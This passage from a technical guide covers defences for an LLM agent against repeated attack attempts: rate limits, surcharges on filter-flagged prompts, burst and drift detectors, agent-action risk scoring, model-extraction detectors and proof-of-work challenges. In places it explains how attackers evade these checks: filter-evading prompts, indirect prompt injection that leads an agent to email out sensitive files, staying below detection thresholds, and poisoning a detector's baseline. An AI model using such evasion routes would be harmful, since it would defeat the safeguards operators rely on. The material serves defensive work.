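In the pseudocode above, a refused request removes no tokens from the bucket, so a client can retry as often as it likes, losing only time. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the minute limit, which makes constant retrying pointless. Legitimate but badly written software can lock itself out this way, though. If the limiter reports the wait, as the pseudocode does, such software can wait that long before retrying.

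A request that gets past the limiter and is then caught by a safety filter is better evidence of an attack. The operator can charge it extra. Suppose an account has P permits a day, an ordinary request costs one permit, a flagged request costs k, and the filter flags a share f of the account's requests. The account can then send about

P / (1 + f × (k − 1))

requests a day. With P = 100 and k = 10, an attacker whose prompts the filter flags 90% of the time gets 11 attempts instead of 100. In the running example, that lowers the attacker's success rate from 31% to about 6%. An honest customer with 1% of messages flagged still gets 92 requests, but one whose work leads the filter to flag 20%, such as a security researcher, gets only 36.

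The calculation may understate the attacker's chances because it assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. The prompts that a filter misses may well be the ones most likely to fool the agent. If an attacker learns to write prompts that the filter flags only 10% of the time, the same surcharge leaves 53 attempts.

SpaceXSI applies a $0.05 surcharge in one of its APIs when its system catches a request that violates its usage guidelines before the model generates anything. At its prices for Grok 4.7, a normal request with 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs about half a cent, so the fee is roughly ten times the normal price. Ten thousand flagged attempts would cost $500, which is a real expense for a casual attacker, but if the attacker used a stolen account, its owner would get the bill.

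An operator can also stop a client after repeated failures. Let's Encrypt found that "zombie clients", which kept requesting certificates for expired domains or broken configurations, made nearly half of all attempts and almost never succeeded. It began counting consecutive failures for each pair of account and domain and automatically pausing requests for that pair. Frank reports that this saved considerable resources without disrupting legitimate traffic. An agent's operator could similarly pause an account's refund requests after several flagged ones in a row while leaving order tracking open. Unlike certificate failures, a safety filter's judgements are ambiguous, so a person should be able to lift the pause.

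### Why Anthropic's limits do not bound a search

Anthropic assigns each organisation a usage tier, which sets its per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each model. New organisations may start in an Evaluation tier with limits below the published ones. Their limits rise automatically as they build a history, and Anthropic describes the low start as part of its defence against fraud and abuse. Three higher tiers cap monthly spend at $500 (Start), $1,000 (Build) and $200,000 (Scale). An organisation that reaches its cap must wait until the next calendar month or obtain a higher limit.

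The lowest published allowance for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests, 2,000,000 input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. At that rate, 10,000 attempts take about 2.5 minutes if each uses at most 500 uncached input tokens and 100 output tokens. Longer attempts reach the token limits before the request limit, so 10,000 attempts four times that size would take ten minutes.

The spend cap adds little protection against a search of this size. A $500 cap stops 10,000 attempts only if they cost more than five cents each. At SpaceXSI's prices for Grok 4.7, a request with 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs $0.0016, so 10,000 of them would cost $16.

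Anthropic also limits how quickly an organisation's usage can grow. Its "ramp limit" is the organisation's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step, so an organisation that suddenly sends far more traffic gets errors even when it is under its ordinary limits. The step differs between models. Suppose the starting amount and the step were both 100,000 input tokens a minute. An attacker with prompts of 500 tokens could send 200 in the first minute, 400 in the second and 600 in the third, and would pass 10,000 during the tenth minute. The ramp limit would quadruple the length of the search, but the search would still finish within ten minutes. OpenAI has a similar rule and advises customers above 1,000,000 input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Such rules give a provider time to adjust its capacity and reduce the effect of a sudden surge in traffic.

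Anthropic's limits have to be high because they apply to whole organisations, some of which serve thousands of people and have good reason to send 4,000 requests a minute. A limit that high allows 5.76 million requests a day, while a search against the example agent reaches two thirds of its goals with a thousand attempts at each. Only the agent's operator can see individual customers, so the operator has to set the limit that bounds a search.

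The operator should also check the limits on every other route to the agent. Anthropic's batch-processing service has separate limits, which allow 200,000 waiting requests even at the lowest level, and it is exempt from the ramp limit. If an operator offers a similar service, attackers can use it to bypass a daily cap that covers only the chat window.

### Counters shared between servers

A busy agent runs on many servers, and an account's requests may arrive at any of them, so the servers need to share one count for each account. If each of ten servers keeps its own bucket with B = 20 and r = 10 a minute, one account can send up to 6,200 requests an hour instead of 620.

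Sharing a count between servers introduces a race condition. In Guan's example, two servers read a counter at 31, each adds one, and both write back 32, so the system accepts two requests but counts only one. Two servers can also both grant the last permit in a bucket. These errors are most likely during a burst, when many requests arrive together. Guan prevents them by reading, checking and writing the count in one indivisible operation inside the shared database.

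Looking up a shared counter takes time, and large services have accepted less accuracy to avoid the delay. Cloudflare's network normally routes all traffic from one address to the same data centre, so its limiter shares counts only within each centre and updates them in the background. Once a client exceeds the limit, the system signals every server in the centre to start blocking it. Desgats reports that this design handled attacks of up to 400,000 requests a second. The approach suits buckets tied to addresses, but an account used from several places at once would have a separate count in each.

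ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks* describes a rate limiter whose client programs let requests through by default and report their counts about every 100 milliseconds. The central service replies with the keys to block. The slowest checks became about ten times faster, and Databricks accepted that traffic would exceed its limits by roughly 5%. It later replaced its fixed windows with token buckets that can go negative, so a customer who exceeds the limit has to wait for the bucket to refill.

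That trade-off makes sense for limits of thousands of requests a second. It could fail badly for an agent with B = 20, because an automated client can send several hundred requests in the 100 milliseconds before the first report. An agent also gains much less from the faster check, because it often needs several seconds to answer, while the network delays at Databricks were 10 to 20 milliseconds. An operator who wants to enforce a small daily cap can therefore check the shared count before every request.

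The operator also has to decide what happens when the shared counter fails. Guan's database can lose recent counts if its main server crashes before copying them, and he accepts this because losing a few counts is better than turning away every legitimate user. That is sensible for ordinary questions to a shop's agent, but the shop may prefer its refund tool to refuse requests until the counter is working again, since a delayed refund does less harm than an unlimited number of false ones.

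### Single requests built to exhaust compute

A limit on the number of requests doesn't stop a sponge attack, in which a single prompt leads the model into extremely long reasoning or output. A bucket that counts tokens will make the sender wait afterwards, but by then the request has already used the operator's compute and delayed other users. A hard cap on output tokens and model calls per request limits the damage and supplies the m in the bound above. The cap has to leave room for the longest legitimate tasks, so an attacker can still use the full amount on every request.

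*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to recognise such prompts before the model runs them. The system compares each prompt with a database of known attacks and rejects it if the meaning is too similar. It then looks for fragments of known attacks hidden in longer, innocent text. A separate language model judges prompts that pass both checks, guided by examples from the database. If an attack still gets through and causes excessive output, another part of the system tests pieces of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model, finds the piece responsible and adds it to the database. This part can also rewrite the judging model's instructions, without retraining.

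The tests used four kinds of attack on LLaMA2 and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On attacks written in fluent, meaningful text, SHIELD scored 100, against 87.57 for a language-model filter and 36.51 for a filter that looks for statistically unusual text. SHIELD's advantage was much smaller on the other attacks. On those that mix meaningful text with gibberish, the statistical filter scored slightly higher than SHIELD, 95.77 against 95.32, although the paper describes SHIELD's scores as consistently the highest.

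An operator cannot work out from an F1 score how many honest requests the system would block, because that depends on how rare attacks are in real traffic. The similarity check takes 97 milliseconds, the search for fragments 63 and the language-model judge 1,600. Every honest request has to pass all three, so it waits about 1.8 seconds. Sivaroopan and colleagues emphasise that catching attacks early avoids the slow judge, but this does not shorten the wait for honest requests. An operator could reduce that wait by sending only some requests to the judge, such as those from new accounts, but would then miss some attacks from the others.

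SHIELD also has to be hit by a new kind of attack before it can learn from it. Its judge is a language model, so a sponge prompt could target the judge too. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest giving the judge a small token budget and treating any prompt that exhausts it as suspicious. SHIELD examines prompts as they arrive, so it would miss padding that a malicious tool returns mid-task.

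## Detecting bursts with a sliding window

A rate limiter checks whether a client has used up its quota, while a burst detector checks whether the client's recent traffic is unusual. A detector misses attacks that resemble honest traffic, so it can't guarantee a cap on attempts, but it can stop an attacker's search long before the quota runs out.

### From a window of requests to a response

The detector first collects a window of traffic, such as everything an account sent in the last ten minutes, or its last 100 requests. For each request it records the time, the text, whether the model or a safety filter refused, and which tools the agent then called. The sliding counters in some rate limiters can supply the traffic volume, but the other measurements need the individual records.

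The detector then reduces the window to a few numbers, called features, and compares them with a baseline, the range of values that windows of honest traffic usually produce. It raises an alarm if a feature, or a score that combines several features, passes a threshold.

The operator has to choose in advance what each alarm will trigger. The mildest response is to slow the account down, for example by cutting the refill rate of its token bucket. Stronger responses are a challenge (such as proof of work), human review, and a block. Because some alarms will be false, the response should get harsher only as the evidence gets stronger. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu and Guo, 2026) does this with two thresholds on a risk score. The agent's action goes ahead if its score is below the lower threshold. Between the two, the system can disable powerful tools, ask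 the user to confirm, or pass the case to a stricter check. Above the upper threshold, it blocks and logs the action.

### What to measure

**Volume** is the number of requests, tokens or tool calls in the window. It is the easiest feature to compute, but it varies widely among legitimate users, as the next part shows.

The coefficient of variation measures how regularly requests arrive. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. A script that sends a message every six seconds scores near 0, requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate score about 1, and requests that come in clumps score higher. Fast, machine-like timing is weak evidence of an attack when the client may be an agent. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied two clusters that serve a commercial coding agent and found that agents rather than people triggered most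 requests, each sent as soon as the last reply and tool results had arrived. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' use of coding agents. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds, and the median pause before a person's next message was 1.4 minutes. An operator who can tell the agent's follow-up requests from messages that come from outside its loop should time only the outside messages.

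**Similarity between prompts** is a better sign of a search, since the attacker keeps rewording one request. The detector converts each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and counts the pairs of prompts whose embeddings are unusually close. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use such a feature in one of their comparison methods, with a cutoff that only 1% of pairs of legitimate prompts exceed. A window of 100 prompts contains 4,950 pairs, so about 50 would normally pass the cutoff. If 30 of the prompts are close rewordings of one request, they add 435 pairs and the share rises from 1% to almost 10%. Legitimate software that fills in a template ("Where is order 1234?") also produces very similar prompts, so it is fairest to compare an account with its own history.

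**The share of refusals** can reveal an attack within a few messages. If the safety filter flags each honest message independently with a 1% chance, the chance of five or more flags among 20 messages is less than two in a million. The true chance is higher, because an honest customer who gets a refusal often rephrases and gets another. This feature becomes less useful as an attacker learns to write prompts that the filter misses.

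**The sequence of tool calls** shows what the agent did, whoever instructed it. Yu and Guo measure, for example, in what share of the last three turns the agent called a high-risk tool, whether the tools grew steadily riskier, whether an email address was new, and how soon the agent messaged an outsider after reading a sensitive file. These features can also reveal an indirect prompt injection.

### A threshold for volume

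Suppose that a business customer's software sends the shop's agent an average of four messages every ten minutes, day and night. If the messages arrive independently and the average rate never changes, the number in a ten-minute window follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k messages is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where λ, the average, is 4. The probability of 12 or more is 0.09%, so an alarm at 12 messages gives a false-positive rate just under 0.1%.

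Honest traffic is usually less even than this. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests to a commercial model platform and found that counts varied more than in a Poisson distribution, where the variance equals the mean. In the least bursty group of models, the busiest 5% of seconds carried about 9.5% of the requests. Among small models, that share reached 15% to 18% in some hours. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) cites a 213-day trace of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services in which burstiness also changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next.

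Agents add to the unevenness because they work in long chains and then wait. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined three production services and found that sessions spent far more time idle than executing. Zhu and colleagues found that one user request led to a median of 2 tool calls, but the average was 10.8 and the 99th percentile was 113. A tool-call threshold based on the average would therefore raise alarms on many ordinary tasks.

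Suppose the average stays at four messages per window, but the variance is 16 instead of 4. *FineServe* models such counts with a negative binomial distribution, the standard alternative. Under that distribution, 5.6% of windows from honest users contain 12 or more messages, about 60 times the false-positive rate the operator expected. To get back below 0.1%, the operator must raise the threshold to 27, which lets an attacker send 26 messages in every window, or about 3,700 a day, without triggering an alarm.

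Setting the threshold from past windows of honest traffic is safer than using a formula. This needs a lot of data, because only ten in 10,000 windows exceed a 0.1% threshold, and one account takes about 70 days to produce 10,000 ten-minute windows. Pooling accounts is quicker but can produce a baseline that fits few of them. *ServeGen* (2025) found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests in one workload at Alibaba's cloud service, so a pooled baseline would mostly describe those 29. The largest clients each had fairly stable burstiness and request lengths, but their request rates rose and fell. For established accounts, a change in volume is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than a change in what they send. New accounts have no history, so the operator has to compare them with other new accounts of the same kind.

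### Small changes that last

Suppose an attacker steals the business customer's password and adds two messages to every ten-minute window, raising the average from four to six. Under the Poisson model, a window would then reach the threshold of 12 only 2% of the time. The first alarm would take about 50 windows, or more than eight hours, and the attacker would have made about 100 attempts by then.

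A cumulative-sum test finds such a change sooner because it carries evidence from one window to the next. After each separate ten-minute window, the detector takes the new count x and updates a running sum S, which starts at zero:

```
S = max(0, S + x − 5)
if S ≥ 13:
    raise an alarm and set S to 0
```

The number 5 lies between the honest average and the average that the operator wants to detect. Honest windows lower the sum by one on average, but it cannot fall below zero, so a quiet night doesn't let an attacker send extra messages before the alarm. Windows that average six messages raise the sum by about one each. The alarm therefore comes after about 13 windows, a little over two hours, when the attacker has made about 26 attempts instead of 100. Under the same Poisson assumption, honest traffic would cause a false alarm about once in 1,600 windows, compared with once in 1,100 for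 the single-window threshold.

Uneven honest traffic can also cause false alarms in the cumulative test, since one busy afternoon can push the sum past the limit of 13. The operator can replay some weeks of honest traffic through the test and raise the limit until false alarms are rare enough. The same update works with other features, such as the number of refusals in each window. The test misses an attacker who keeps the average below the subtracted number, because the sum then keeps falling back to zero.

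### How many alarms are real

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because windows without an attack vastly outnumber windows with one. With a million windows of the first kind and ten of the second, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate raises 1,000 false alarms. If it catches nine of the ten attacks, fewer than 1% of its 1,009 alarms are real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take one person about 84 hours.

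For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to nine in a million. Few operators have enough data from honest users to measure a rate that low. A second check on every alarm is more practical. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones, about 10 false alarms and 8 true ones remain. This works only if the second check relies on different evidence. If the alarm was for near-identical prompts, checking prompt similarity would help little, but checking refusals or tool calls might help a lot.

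The harm from false alarms also depends on the response. Asking 1,000 honest customers to confirm a refund does little harm, but blocking them would be a serious failure. Customers who produce more windows also get more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window, a customer who produces one window a day gets a false alarm about every three years, while a company whose software produces 100 windows a day gets one about every ten days.

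### Scoring what an agent does

Yu and Guo based their detector on payment-fraud systems, which compare a purchase with the customer's recent behaviour. Before the agent runs a tool, the detector computes 42 features of the conversation so far and feeds them to a set of small decision trees. The features cover the current prompt, earlier retries and denied actions in the session, the proposed tool, whether untrusted or sensitive content is present, and how risk has changed across turns.

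The researchers had no public dataset of labelled multi-turn attacks, so they generated 12,000 interactions from templates. The attacks followed four patterns, such as reading a sensitive file, then emailing it to an outsider. The test set held 1,200 honest interactions and 1,200 attacks, and the detector scored each one after every turn. Three of the comparison methods used embeddings from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Two of those three looked only at the current turn and gave identical results, so the table shows them as one.

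| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Embedding of the current turn | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% | 43 ms |
| Embedding of the last three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 77% | 43 ms |
| 42 features | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of checks on attack interactions that raised an alarm. Recall can be much lower than the share of attacks stopped, because an attack's early turns may look harmless and the detector needs to raise only one alarm before the damage is done. The detector also had the highest AUC, 0.97, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack case above a randomly chosen honest one.

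The 11 features that track how risk changes across turns mattered most. They stopped 87% of attacks on their own, and removing them from the full set lowered the share from 94% to 76%. The full detector stops 94% of attacks in this comparison but 92% in the main results, and its F1 score is 0.81 in one and 0.76 in the other. Yu and Guo do not explain the difference. Removing the features about untrusted and sensitive content raised the share stopped to 97%, so more features did not always help.

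Half of the test interactions were attacks, so the precision of 0.90 would be much lower in use, where attacks are rarer. If the checks were also split about evenly, a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.66 imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. With one attack check in a thousand, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. By the same calculation, the embedding of the last three turns has a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, and roughly 9% of its alarms would be real. An operator with few attacks and few reviewers might prefer that slower method, or raise the threshold of the faster one.

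The attacks also suited this detector, because several of its features target patterns that the templates produced, such as the number of turns between a sensitive read and an outgoing message. Real attackers vary more. The features count turns rather than seconds, so the detector cannot distinguish a thousand attempts in a minute from a thousand in a month. It can recognise a single attack in progress, but an operator needs other features to notice repeated attempts from one account.

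### Recognising an attempt to copy a model

Someone trying to copy a model may send only harmless questions, so neither refusals nor tool calls reveal much. *PRADA* (2018), the best-known early detector for this attack, measures the distance between each new query and the client's nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. Among honest queries, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who generates artificial queries at chosen distances distorts that curve. Once a client has sent more than 100 queries, PRADA runs a statistical test of whether the distances still fit the curve.

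On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, it caught all four attacks only with a threshold that caused many false alarms when an honest client sent a series of photos of the same sign, as an approaching car would. The paper estimates that an attacker could hide by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries, or by using enough accounts. When Liu and colleagues ran the original version on text queries, it did no better than chance, raising alarms on 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of attack streams.

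Liu and colleagues compare whole windows instead. Their detector takes 1,500 queries, converts them to embeddings and compares them with an equally large sample of past honest queries. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the honest sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the window contains a cluster of unusual queries, the first average rises relative to the third. The detector repeats the comparison with 20 honest samples and averages the results. It needs no examples of attacks, and sets its threshold by comparing honest samples with each other 1,000 times and taking the value that 95% of the results fall below.

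The measured false-positive rate was 0.3%, below the 5% one might expect from a 95% threshold. This is probably because the averaging removes much of the random variation. With one honest sample instead of 20, the rate was 5.3%.

Liu and colleagues compared MMD with six other methods, all adapted to the same windows, on 14 pairings of attack queries with honest ones. They mixed the two kinds of query in different proportions to imitate an attack hidden in ordinary traffic. The table shows the share of windows that raised an alarm for MMD, the adapted PRADA, and Mahalanobis distance, which scores each query by its distance from the centre of honest traffic.

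| Attack queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

When attack queries make up 5% of a window, it contains 75 of them and 1,425 honest ones. Mahalanobis distance catches more of these windows than MMD, but it also flags one honest window in seven. MMD's detection rate at 5% varied widely between pairings. It caught every window in two of them and only 4% in two others, where the honest queries were general-knowledge questions and the attacker's came from Wikipedia text. In a test on one pairing, the attacker picked queries that looked more like honest ones, and detection at 5% fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%. The copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76%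 to 67%.

The false-positive rate of 0.3% is based on about six alarms in 2,100 test windows of honest traffic, so the true rate is uncertain. Still, large windows ease the base-rate problem because there are fewer of them. At that rate, a service with 1.5 million queries a day would fill 1,000 windows and get about three false alarms daily. However, each alarm covers 1,500 queries, and the detector does not identify which of them caused it.

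The honest sample used as the baseline has to be free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues contaminated 1% of it with attack queries, detection at the 5% level dropped from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows because ordinary traffic differed from the contaminated baseline. An operator who automatically updates the baseline from recent traffic may train the detector to accept a slow attack. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from trusted data, controlling each update and checking the false-positive rate on recent honest traffic.

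### How long the window should be

A longer window makes a weak attack easier to see. Suppose that honest requests follow the Poisson model at a rate of λ a minute and an attacker adds a requests a minute. Over w minutes the attack adds a × w requests, while the honest count typically varies by √(λ × w). The attack reaches three times that variation, and so begins to stand out, when

w ≈ 9 × λ / a²

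For the business customer, λ is 0.4. An attacker who adds 0.2 requests a minute begins to stand out after 90 minutes and 18 attempts. One who adds 0.1 a minute begins to stand out after six hours and 36 attempts. Halving the pace quadruples the detection time and doubles the number of attempts the attacker can make before then.

The same pattern appeared in five of Liu and colleagues' pairings. When attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, windows of 100 queries caught 1.2% of the attacks and windows of 1,500 caught 74.4%. Lowering the threshold from the 95% level to the 90% level raised the detection rate for the 1,500-query windows to 83.6%, but it also raised false alarms from none to 1.6%.

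Long windows react more slowly to a sudden burst. The business customer sends 576 messages on an average day, and under the Poisson model a 24-hour window needs a threshold of about 650 for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A burst would therefore get through about 75 messages before the alarm, compared with 8 with the ten-minute threshold of 12. An operator can run both windows if reviewers can handle the combined false alarms.

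A window of 1,500 queries may also take too long to fill. An account limited to 100 requests a day needs 15 days. Pooling traffic from many accounts fills the window within minutes on a busy service, but other customers' requests then dilute the attack without any effort from the attacker. If the window covers only one account, the attacker has to send the harmless-looking requests too. Keeping attack queries down to 5% takes 19 other requests for each one, so the 100-request limit allows only five attack queries a day.

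## Issuing a proof-of-work challenge

When a detector flags an account, the operator can make the account's client solve a proof-of-work challenge before the agent answers. The usual design comes from Hashcash, which dates to 1997 (Back, 2002) and was first meant to throttle abuse of email and of anonymous remailers, which forward mail without revealing the sender. An agent's server can send the client a challenge, so the operator can use the interactive version of Hashcash. Another version, in which senders make up their own challenge, is for cases where the server cannot send one first.

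### The exchange

The puzzle relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows how to choose an input that gives a desired output, so a client that needs a hash starting with 20 zero bits has to keep trying inputs.

1. The client asks for a challenge. The server replies with a fresh random value R, a difficulty d and an expiry time. It signs these, together with the account's name, using a secret key.
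2. The client appends a counter to R and hashes the result. It tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until the hash starts with d zero bits.
3. The client sends its message along with the signed challenge and the counter that worked.
4. The server checks the signature and the expiry time, and looks up whether anyone has used R before. It then computes one hash. If that hash starts with d zeros, the server marks R as used and passes the message to the agent.

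Because each challenge is signed, the server doesn't have to store it. *Hashcash verification in Apigee Edge (proof-of-work verification)*, a 2016 guide for operators of web interfaces, gives the server's checking time as under a millisecond, for work that might take the client 200 to 1,200 milliseconds.

### How long the search takes

Each hash starts with d zeros with probability 2^(−d), so the client needs 2^d tries on average. Failed tries bring it no closer to a solution. The chance that it is still searching after m times the average is

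(1 − 2^(−d))^(m × 2^d) ≈ e^(−m)

Half of all searches end within 0.69 times the average, while 5% take more than three times the average and 0.7% more than five times.

At d = 20, a solver needs 1,048,576 hashes on average. ALTCHA, which makes proof-of-work software for websites, publishes solving times for a challenge with 100,000 possible answers. A MacBook Pro with an M3 Pro chip took 0.33 seconds, an iPhone 12 mini took 0.83 and a Samsung Galaxy A14, a budget phone, took 2.5. If each device tried all 100,000 answers, the laptop computed about 300,000 hashes a second, the iPhone 120,000 and the Galaxy 40,000. (If they found the answer halfway through on average, these rates should be halved and the times below doubled.) Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card.

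| Difficulty | Average hashes | Laptop browser | iPhone 12 mini | Galaxy A14 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 1.6 s | 0.000002 s |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 s | 8.7 s | 26 s | 0.00004 s |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 55 s | 2.3 min | 7 min | 0.0006 s |

At d = 20, the card could solve about 26,000 challenges a second. This figure comes from password-cracking software, so a puzzle solver might run somewhat slower, but the gap between the card and the laptop is too large for that to matter. Raising the difficulty doesn't close the gap, because each extra bit doubles the work for every device. At d = 32, the card takes 0.16 seconds and the laptop about four hours.

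Solving time also depends on the software. In mCaptcha's *PoW performance*, a solver compiled to WebAssembly, a format that browsers run at close to full speed, finished a puzzle with a difficulty factor of 4,500,000 in under five seconds. That suggests about a million hashes a second, several times the rate of ALTCHA's laptop. Cap's *Benchmark*, also with a compiled solver, reports 0.8 seconds on two low-end phones and 0.2 seconds on an M3 MacBook. An operator therefore has to time the solver it will actually use on the cheapest phones its customers have.

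### Making the wait predictable

On the Galaxy, one search in twenty at d = 20 would take more than 79 seconds, and no progress bar could warn the customer. Friendly Captcha's *Proof-of-Work CAPTCHA* describes a remedy, which is to replace one hard puzzle with several easier ones. Sixteen puzzles at d = 16 take the same 1,048,576 hashes on average. But lucky and unlucky searches partly cancel out, so the chance of needing more than twice the average falls from 13.5% to about 0.07%, and the page can show how many of the sixteen are done. The server then has to check sixteen hashes instead of one, which is still very little. (Friendly Captcha's own table overstates the odds of a long wait, because its program counts people who have just found their last solution as still searching.)

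ALTCHA recommends a mode in which the server chooses the answer in advance. With its suggested settings, the answer lies between 5,000 and 10,000, so the unluckiest client does only twice the work of the luckiest. This mode adds work for the server, which must compute the target when it prepares the challenge.

Using sixteen puzzles or a fixed answer also allows finer steps in difficulty. With a single puzzle, requiring one more zero bit doubles the wait, which is a large jump for someone on a slow phone. Friendly Captcha avoids this by reading the first 32 bits of the hash as a number and accepting any value below a threshold. A threshold of 4,096 matches d = 20, and lowering it to 2,731 makes the puzzle 1.5 times as hard.

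### Puzzles that need memory

A graphics card is fast at hash searches because it runs thousands of them side by side, and each needs almost no memory. Memory-hard functions remove much of this advantage by filling a large block of memory on each try and reading through it repeatedly. ALTCHA's *Proof of Work (PoW)* suggests Argon2id, a memory-hard function designed for storing passwords, with 64 to 128 MB per try. A card with 32 GB of memory can hold at most about 500 tries of 64 MB at once, however many cores it has, and all of them must share the card's memory bandwidth.

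Each Argon2id try is slow, so the search has to be short. ALTCHA suggests an answer between 100 and 200 for Argon2id, whereas a SHA-256 puzzle might need a million tries. The memory required also has to fit on customers' phones. The site dnsdoh.art uses 32 MiB in its tests, which it considers low enough for a browser challenge to avoid stalling a cheap phone. Every browser has SHA-256 built in, but none has Argon2id, so the page must supply a WebAssembly version.

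Memory-hard functions also make solutions slower to check. If the server must run Argon2id to check a solution, a thousand false solutions arriving together could occupy 64 GB of its memory. An attacker could exhaust the server without solving any puzzles. In ALTCHA's fixed-answer mode, the server can avoid this by comparing the client's result with a signature it prepared earlier.

The Tor Project, which develops an anonymity network, faced the same choice when it designed puzzles for onion services, websites that visitors reach only through Tor. Its first draft, *A First Take at PoW Over Introduction Circuits*, used Argon2 to limit what attackers gain from graphics cards and custom chips. According to the project's *Onion service proof-of-work*, the current scheme uses Equi-X, which was developed for this purpose. Equi-X also aims to narrow the gap between ordinary processors and graphics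 cards, but its solutions are very fast to check. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers, gets around all these designs because it can use the memory of every computer in it.

### Making each solution count once

Several details of the exchange prevent an attacker from computing one solution and using it many times. The random value R stops clients from solving puzzles before they ask for a challenge. The account's name in the signed challenge prevents one account from using another's solution. Without it, an account that the operator has given d = 24 could submit the solution to an easy challenge issued to a new account. Signing the difficulty stops the client from lowering it.

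An operator could also tie the solution to the text of the message, but the client then couldn't start computing until the customer had finished typing. Friendly Captcha hides most of the wait by solving the puzzle while the user fills out a form, and a chat page could do the same while the customer writes. If each solution is valid for only one message, it makes little difference which message that is. If one solution instead covers a session of 50 messages, an attacker needs only a fiftieth as much computation per attempt.

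The expiry time limits how long a client can store solutions for a later burst, but it also has to give slow devices enough time to finish. At d = 20, about 10% of searches on the Galaxy would fail with a one-minute limit, and hardly any would fail with a five-minute limit. But an RTX 5090 could solve nearly eight million such puzzles in five minutes, so the operator should also limit how many open challenges an account can hold, perhaps to three.

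Finally, the server has to refuse a solution it has already accepted, or one solution could be reused for a thousand requests. It needs to remember each R only until the challenge expires. At 100 messages a second and a five-minute expiry, the list of used values holds 30,000 entries. If several servers check solutions, they must look up R and mark it as used in one indivisible operation, as with the shared counters of a rate limiter. Flaws in the puzzle software can also let clients skip the work entirely. GitLab's *Altcha Proof-of-Work obfuscation mode cryptanalytic break* describes such a flaw in one mode of ALTCHA's software from version 0.8.0 onwards.

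### Raising the difficulty

The puzzle's difficulty can vary with load. In the Tor Project's scheme, the onion service suggests an effort level, which rises when requests pile up in its queue and falls when the service is idle. If the queue never overflows, the level drops to zero and clients skip the puzzle. The Tor Project's *Common protocol* shows requests entering a priority queue, and the first draft explains that their place in it depends on how much effort the client put into the puzzle. A client can therefore do extra work to move ahead in the queue.

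An agent's operator who copies this should measure load by the model calls in progress, because one message can lead to 5 calls or 40. Tying difficulty to load also raises it for everyone. If a flood raises it from 16 to 20, the customer with the Galaxy waits 26 seconds instead of 1.6, while an attacker with a graphics card notices no delay. A later Tor Project proposal reports that attackers can artificially raise the suggested effort and so use the puzzle itself to deny service, and it proposes a new algorithm for adjusting the effort. An operator can limit the damage by capping the difficulty at a level the slowest customers can still manage.

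Raising the difficulty for suspicious accounts spares the others. The shop might ask for d = 16 from new accounts, nothing from customers with a long history, and d = 20 from any account whose suspicion score passes a lower threshold. Someone the detector flags by mistake would wait only a few seconds, so a puzzle suits weak evidence better than a block does. Human review is a better response to a very high score, because raising d from 20 to 24 would make an honest phone user wait minutes without delaying a well-equipped attacker as long.

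### Pricing a query by what it reveals

An operator worried about attackers copying its model could set the hardest proof-of-work challenges for the queries that reveal the most about it. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) built such a system for image classifiers in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*.

To measure what an answer reveals, they used a method from privacy research called PATE. The operator trains many "teacher" models on parts of the training data, and each teacher votes on the class of the incoming image. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any particular piece of training data and reveals little about it. If they are divided, it reveals more. The calculation adds random noise of size σ to the votes and estimates the chance that the noise changes the winner:

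½ × Σ erfc((n* − n_i) / (2σ))

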